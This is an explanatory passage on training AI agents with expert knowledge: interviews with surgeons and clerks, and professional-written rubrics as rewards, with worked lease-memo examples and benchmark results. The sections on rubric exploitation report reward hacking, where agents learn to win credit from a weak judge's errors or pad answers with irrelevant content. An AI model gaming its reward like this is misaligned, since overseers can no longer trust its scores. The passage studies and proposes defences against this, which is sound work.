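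The builder can also test the answer against recorded decisions. If the three-day rule correctly predicts 180 of 200, the builder can ask about the other 20 in the next interview. Those customers may have complained before, or the clerk may not really follow the rule. This works much as TEIRESIAS did, and it offers some protection against invented reasons, because they will often fail to predict what the clerk does. *Workflow-to-Skill*, which flags cases that the recordings don't cover, could supply further questions.

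The rise from 44% to 66% is the most direct measure of what questions add, and the thigh-artery study suggests that having the instruments at hand also helps. But neither result isolates the effect of experts watching their own recordings. Sullivan's interviewer used the films to prepare questions about the colonoscopies, and there was no comparison group that answered questions without the films.

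There is better evidence that the fuller lists improve teaching. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to ordinary instruction or to instruction based on the merged list. When they performed the operation on a model, the merged-list group averaged 17.75 out of 19 points and the ordinary-instruction group averaged 15.14. The graders didn't know who had received which instruction. However, the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the teaching material, and the merged-list group had practised with a guide based on it. That group's instructor was also one of the surgeons interviewed. The groups did not differ significantly on a written knowledge test.

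A meta-analysis of studies of training in general, cited in the neonatal review, found that trainees whose instruction was based on cognitive task analysis scored an average of 0.871 standard deviations higher than those taught in other ways. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee taught this way would do better than about 81% of the others.

All of these learners were people, and there is much less evidence about AI agents. In 2023, the British self-driving company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, a model trained partly on expert drivers' spoken commentary as they drove. It could describe a road scene and explain driving decisions but did not control a car, so it provided no evidence on whether commentary leads to better driving or a better reward. The surgical results also suggest that such commentary leaves out many decisions unless someone asks about them. Even a complete account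 may not be enough, because in Jiang and colleagues' test on office tasks, the skills written by experts were the most complete but barely helped the agent.

Interviewing is also expensive. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of focused expertise, and their own analysis took about 30 hours. At $200 an hour, the top of the range that *60 Minutes* reported for people who train AI systems, 30 hours would cost $6,000 for one procedure. The framework for scoring surgery takes even more effort, typically involving more than 15 experts over three to six months. A builder could not afford to do this for each of a thousand refund tasks, but would not need to, because the clerks' answer about late parcels applies to every order in the shop.

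## Rubrics written by professionals: scoring work that has no single right answer

The interviews with surgeons produced checklists that can score both students' work and an AI agent's. Researchers use such checklists, called rubrics, as rewards when they train language models to write legal memos, medical advice and other work that can be good in many ways. Anyone can read a rubric's criteria, whereas a learned critic's standards are hard to extract. But training optimizes the total score, which an agent can sometimes raise without doing better work.

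### From criteria to a score

The usual formula is a weighted average:

R = (w_1 s_1 + … + w_K s_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k. A language model called the judge reads the agent's work and sets s_k to 1 if the work meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

Suppose a law firm wants memos on whether a client can end a lease early. Its rubric gives 5 points for a reasoned analysis of the client's situation, 3 for citing the controlling statute and 2 for practical next steps. A memo that misses only the statute scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. A supervising lawyer would still reject it, because the statute could reverse the memo's conclusion.

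The firm could instead give 0 to any memo that omits the statute, or give credit only to memos that meet every criterion.

| What the memo gets right | Weighted average | Veto on the statute | All criteria required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Everything except the next steps | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Everything except the statute | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the statute and the next steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

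GRPO compares attempts only with others in the same group, so the order of the scores matters more than the 0.7 itself. Suppose seven of eight memos miss only the statute, and the eighth cites it and gives next steps but has a poor analysis. Under the weighted average, the eighth memo has an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38, so training discourages the only attempt that found the statute. The veto reverses the signs of these advantages. Raising the statute's weight from 3 to 6 would also put the eighth memo ahead, with a score of 8/13 against 7/13.

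The veto also has drawbacks. If none of the eight memos cites the statute, they all score 0 and the agent learns nothing from them, even about analysis. A single mistake by the judge can reduce a good memo's reward to 0.

Requiring an agent to meet every criterion is stricter still. If its failures were independent, an agent that meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time would meet all of them on only 36% of tasks. Researchers therefore often give partial credit during training and report the stricter measure when they test.

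### Criteria taken from a finished answer

Writing a separate rubric for every task takes a lot of expert time. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write the rubrics instead. The team works at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. For each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, a model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these categories 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

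They tried both the weighted average and a looser method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall, but it doesn't show which criteria the agent lost points on.

To compare rubrics with simpler judges, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria from physicians. All the rubric methods in this table use the single mark.

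| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge gives a mark without guidance | 23.9% |
| RL, judge compares the response with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model wrote the rubric without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, model wrote the rubric from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| RL, physicians wrote the rubric | 34.8% |

Much of the benefit came from showing the judge the reference answer, which added 7.8 percentage points. Turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's, even though the test itself used physicians' rubrics, which should have given the physicians an advantage.

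The researchers used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge in training and in their main evaluation, so an agent that had learned to exploit the judge's quirks would have scored well in both. Agents trained with rubrics also did better on a multiple-choice science test, which depends much less on a judge, but the relative gain was smaller, at up to 7% compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

A rubric that a model derives from finished work has some of the same gaps as a recording. If the reference memo discusses three court cases, the model may write a criterion for each, even if the lawyer would have accepted any one of them. The model also has to guess what mistakes to penalize, because the finished memo doesn't show them.

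### Criteria that professionals write themselves

Professionals can write criteria that accept alternative answers and penalize mistakes. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), another Scale AI project, 182 specialists in law and finance wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. One criterion gives credit for any two of six ways to time a bank's payments. Others have negative weights, such as one that penalizes discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

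The weights run from −10 to +10. Akyürek and colleagues reserve +8 to +10 for criteria that a response must meet to answer the question adequately. A response that misses one of these criteria should therefore fail, but the score is just a sum divided by the total of the positive weights. If that total is 100, a response that misses one 10-point criterion can still score 0.9.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tests such rubrics as rewards. Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data to AI developers, employs all of the paper's researchers and benefits if customers decide that expert rubrics are worth paying for. The company's experts wrote 75 public test prompts and 1,000 training prompts, mostly for writing and planning tasks, with 10 to 40 criteria each. A second expert reviewed each rubric, which may have caught some of what the first left unsaid.

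The experts begin by working out what the user wants. For example, a user who writes a fluent Spanish summary of an economics article and asks for help with their Spanish doesn't need a beginner's vocabulary list. A criterion based on the literal request would train the agent to supply one.

The expert then tests each criterion on the judge:

1. Grade a sample response by hand and check that the judge agrees.
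2. If it doesn't, look for ambiguity in the criterion and rewrite it.
3. Edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too.

One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted the words "his heart" as a violation. The judge's verdict matched the expert's once the criterion specified poetic alliteration, meaning repeated consonants at the start of stressed syllables.

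The reward combines three kinds of criteria:

r = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria broken

A response loses no points for missing a bonus and gains none for avoiding a penalty. In the ComplexConstraints training run, however, Mehta and colleagues made every criterion required and set α and β to zero, so the reward was the fraction of criteria met. A response that met 28 of 30 earned 0.93 whichever two it missed. In the lease example, the controlling statute would count the same as the next steps.

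### A simulated support department

The same company built an environment that resembles the refund clerk's shop. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), an agent works in the customer-support department of a simulated business, with 23 software tools and more than 2,500 stored items such as customers and orders. The agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion the experts wrote.

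These tasks test more than the ability to operate software. When a search for "Vortex Labs" finds nothing because the database stores the name without a space, a good agent tries another spelling. When a customer wrote that a package had arrived a few hours earlier, GPT-5 failed to infer that the customer wanted a return and not a cancellation.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 900 ComplexConstraints prompts and the much larger GLM 4.6 in CoreCraft.

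| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints | New prompts of the same kind, average share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| ComplexConstraints | AdvancedIF, following complex instructions | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| ComplexConstraints | MultiChallenge, long conversations | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| CoreCraft | New tasks of the same kind, all criteria met | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| CoreCraft | BFCL Parallel, calling software functions | 91.0% | 95.5% |
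| CoreCraft | τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| CoreCraft | Toolathlon, long tasks with many tools | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The improvements on outside tests are the most useful evidence because other teams designed them. The small model was trained on single prompts but improved most on conversations, where it has to keep following earlier instructions. Mehta and colleagues suggest that both require the same skill of keeping track of many requirements. The ComplexConstraints figures come from a single training run, and the researchers do not identify which of their design decisions caused the gains.

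It is also unclear whether experts had to write the rubrics. The gain of 8.4 percentage points on AdvancedIF is larger than the 6.7 points that another method, RIFL, achieved with model-written rubrics on prompts closer to the test. Mehta and colleagues call this comparison "suggestive rather than controlled", because the two projects started from different models and trained them differently. A controlled test would train one model twice on the same prompts, once with each kind of rubric. Gunjal and colleagues came closer to this and found no advantage for the physicians' rubrics. But Mehta and colleagues cite other work in which judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with model-written ones. The results may differ because Gunjal's models had good reference answers to work from.

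### Turning a hundred gradings into a rubric

Experts can also grade a small sample of the agent's attempts and explain their verdicts. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this at the investment company Vanguard. Their agent rewrites a question as a search query, and specialists graded about 100 rewrites. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points:

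| Criterion | Weight | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the question's intent | 0.35 | 2 |
| Keeps names, dates and other key details | 0.25 | 1 |
| Is specific enough | 0.25 | 1 |
| Is a clean, well-formed query | 0.15 | 2 |

The example scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15, or 0.75. The researchers combine this score with a graded score for how well the search worked, which makes up 55% to 85% of the reward.

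A finer scale gives GRPO more to learn from because attempts at the same task receive different rewards more often. If an agent succeeds at a task 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 43% of groups. In the researchers' test, when the reward depended only on whether the agent found the answer, rewards differed in 6.5% of groups. The graded search score raised this to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to 44.6%, so nearly all of the increase came from grading the search results.

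The rubric mainly improved the quality of the queries. Searching with the original question returned the answer among the top three results 71.91% of the time. Rewriting the question after pass-or-fail training lowered this to 67.96%, training with the graded search score gave 71.94%, and adding the rubric gave 74.00%. The reported gain of six percentage points is over the pass-or-fail rewriter, which did worse than the original question. The gain over the original question is about two points. The test used general-knowledge questions, so it doesn't show whether the method works for finance.

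### How often professionals agree

Even with a good rubric, professionals can disagree about whether a piece of work meets it. For PRBench, two experts and several model judges graded responses to 101 tasks, criterion by criterion. Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

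The two experts' kappa was 0.589. If each had marked half of the criteria as met, chance agreement would be 50%, and this kappa would mean they agreed on about 79% of criteria. The judge the researchers chose, OpenAI's o4-mini, had an average kappa of 0.603 with the two experts, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Akyürek and colleagues also report 93.9% agreement from independent experts who read the finished criteria and marked whether each was accurate and relevant. Accepting someone else's criterion is easier than thinking of it, so the figure doesn't show that a second expert would have written a similar rubric.

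For HealthBench, usually two physicians judged whether a response met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 29,511 such cases from 186 physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of them. They disagreed most often (30.0%) on responses that might need to ask for more context. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people guessing at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. That gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, well below PRBench's. These cases cover only 34 general criteria, and physicians may agree more on specific ones. Akyürek and colleagues note that the reported agreement between model judges and experts was also lower for HealthBench than for PRBench.

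Some of this disagreement comes from vague criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, found that physicians often disagreed about plausible responses that left something implicit, such as the point at which a symptom becomes an emergency. A criterion requiring the response to state this threshold would settle many such cases.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares finished documents with each other instead of scoring them against criteria. The tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compared the documents without being told who or what had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The professionals could sometimes guess the source from its style,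 since OpenAI's models often used dashes and Grok's outputs occasionally included its name. The benchmark also excludes tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, where agreement might be lower.

### What disagreement means for a reward

Disagreement among experts limits how often any judge can agree with them, but a judge can still agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other. Suppose that in every GDPval comparison, 82.4% of professionals prefer one document and the rest prefer the other. Two randomly chosen professionals would agree 71% of the time (0.824² + 0.176²), while a judge that always chose the majority's favourite would agree with a randomly chosen professional 82.4% of the time.

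At the other extreme, professionals might be unanimous in 42% of comparisons and evenly split in the rest. They would again agree with each other 71% of the time, but no judge could agree with them more often than that. The limit for GDPval lies between these two extremes, depending on how the disagreement is distributed. Because a judge's limit can be higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other, o4-mini could agree with PRBench's experts slightly more than they agreed among themselves.

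Where professionals are evenly split, a reward can only reflect chance or one person's taste. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If eight memos are equally good but the judge's scores differ by 0.02, the advantages are as large as if the scores had differed by 0.5. A builder could treat small differences as ties, drop the criteria that experts dispute, or have the firm decide which style it wants.

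Two judges with the same rate of agreement can also differ greatly as rewards. If one judge's errors are random, they partly cancel out over thousands of attempts. If the other gives credit to every memo that mentions leases, the agent will learn to mention leases to earn that credit.

### How agents exploit a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), by a Scale AI team that includes Gunjal, measured how much this happens. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A panel of three more capable models, not used in training, graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

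On science questions before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit for 19.8% of criteria and wrongly withheld it for 4.4%, measured against the panel's majority verdict. Gunjal and colleagues had also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the agent had just begun to earn credit for and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

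| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credit the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. The medical agent's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end of training. The panel can make mistakes, but two separate measures show the same problem.

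The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the lease example, a judge might give full credit to a memo that cites the statute but doesn't explain why it applies, as the criterion also requires. It might treat the statute as implied when the memo never mentions it, or accept a different statute on the same subject. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in almost the same proportions.

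A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something important out. Even when a model was trained with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred its responses, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the criteria in these datasets had positive weights, and many only required the response to mention something. Under such a rubric, a memo that lists ten statutes will probably earn the 3 points for including the right one and lose none for the nine wrong ones. However, the judges without a rubric were also language models, so professionals might not share their preference.

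It is usually hard to tell when an agent begins to exploit a judge, because real judges have many overlapping biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases in a judge. This let them reproduce the hacking reliably, see when the reward began to diverge from quality, and test an AI agent that looks for that moment in training logs.

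### Stopping early, changing the criteria and repairing them

Mahmoud and colleagues greatly reduced hacking by using a strong judge, but it costs much more to run. They also found a cheaper way to tell when to stop training with a weak judge. They show the agent the rubric, have it write responses, and calculate how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the agent learns what the rubric requires. When it stops rising, further reward probably comes from the judge's mistakes. Stopping then limits the damage from hacking but doesn't eliminate it. In all four main runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did, while the training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end.

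Another remedy is to revise the criteria during training, since the people who write a rubric can't foresee every trick. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare the current agent's responses with those of a reference model and write new criteria from the differences. They reported improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics on several tests. In the lease example, such a comparison could reveal the lists of irrelevant statutes and lead to a penalty for them. DR Tulu, a system for research questions, also revises its criteria, using newly found evidence as well as differences between responses. Both methods move the rubric further from what the professionals wrote, so the professionals would need to check the additions.

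*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly omitting some criteria at each training step, so that the agent doesn't train against a fixed rubric. Every 20 steps, the researchers compare the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's on questions unlike those in training. With equal weights, however, each criterion still has the same influence on average. Dropout may make it harder to exploit a particular combination of criteria, but the agent will still be rewarded for exploiting a criterion that the judge always misreads.

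*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training starts, and presents this as a complement to remedies applied during training. Surge AI edits responses to see whether the verdict changes, which serves the same purpose. Mehta and colleagues looked through a sample of responses from before and after training and saw no systematic loss of quality, but this is weaker evidence than grading by an independent panel.

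### Using the structure as well as the total

Adding up the criteria also discards information about what the agent can't yet do. A memo with a good analysis but no statute can get the same reward as one with the statute but a poor analysis, even if the agent hardly ever finds the statute and almost always writes a good analysis.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, use the criteria to direct practice towards such weaknesses. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for thousands of science questions into groups and links most of them to six shared capabilities, such as explaining causes or designing experiments. Each training step then works as follows:

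1. The agent writes four trial responses to a question. Their scores, combined with results from earlier questions, identify its weakest capability.
2. The agent writes eight more responses for training. If it rarely does well on that capability, four of them receive guidance towards it, through small changes to the probability of each next word.
3. The update treats all eight as answers to the original question. It gives less weight to responses that the agent would have been unlikely to write without guidance.
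4. Responses that do well on the weak capability receive extra credit. The method cancels this adjustment if it would reverse the order of two responses that both the overall score and the weak capability rank the same way.

If finding the right law were the weak capability, step 4 would favour the memo with the statute over the one with the good analysis, even if their totals were equal. Unlike a veto, step 4 would not remove all credit from the other memo.

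Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,460 questions. They used one judge in training and a different one to grade the open-ended tests.

| Training | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | GPQA-Diamond | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.49 | 81.44 | 42.80 | 50.82 |
| Ordinary rubric rewards | 69.37 | 84.02 | 45.20 | 54.93 |
| Rewards and practice based on the rubric's structure | 71.92 | 85.84 | 47.60 | 55.01 |

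The method scored about two percentage points higher than ordinary rubric training on three tests and almost the same on RubricHub, the source of the training questions. To find the weak capability, it needed four more responses per question than ordinary training, an increase of 50%.

The researchers then removed parts of the method and tested each version on 128 other questions. The full method scored 55.40 and ordinary rubric training scored 54.31, but the score fell to 48.37 without the guidance and 48.48 without the extra credit. Surprisingly, using only one of the two parts did much worse than using neither. The two parts may depend on each other, or results may vary a lot between training runs.

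The method also relies on the judge to identify the agent's weakest skill. If the judge often fails to recognise a correct citation, finding the statute will look like the weakest skill, and the agent will get extra practice at something it can already do.
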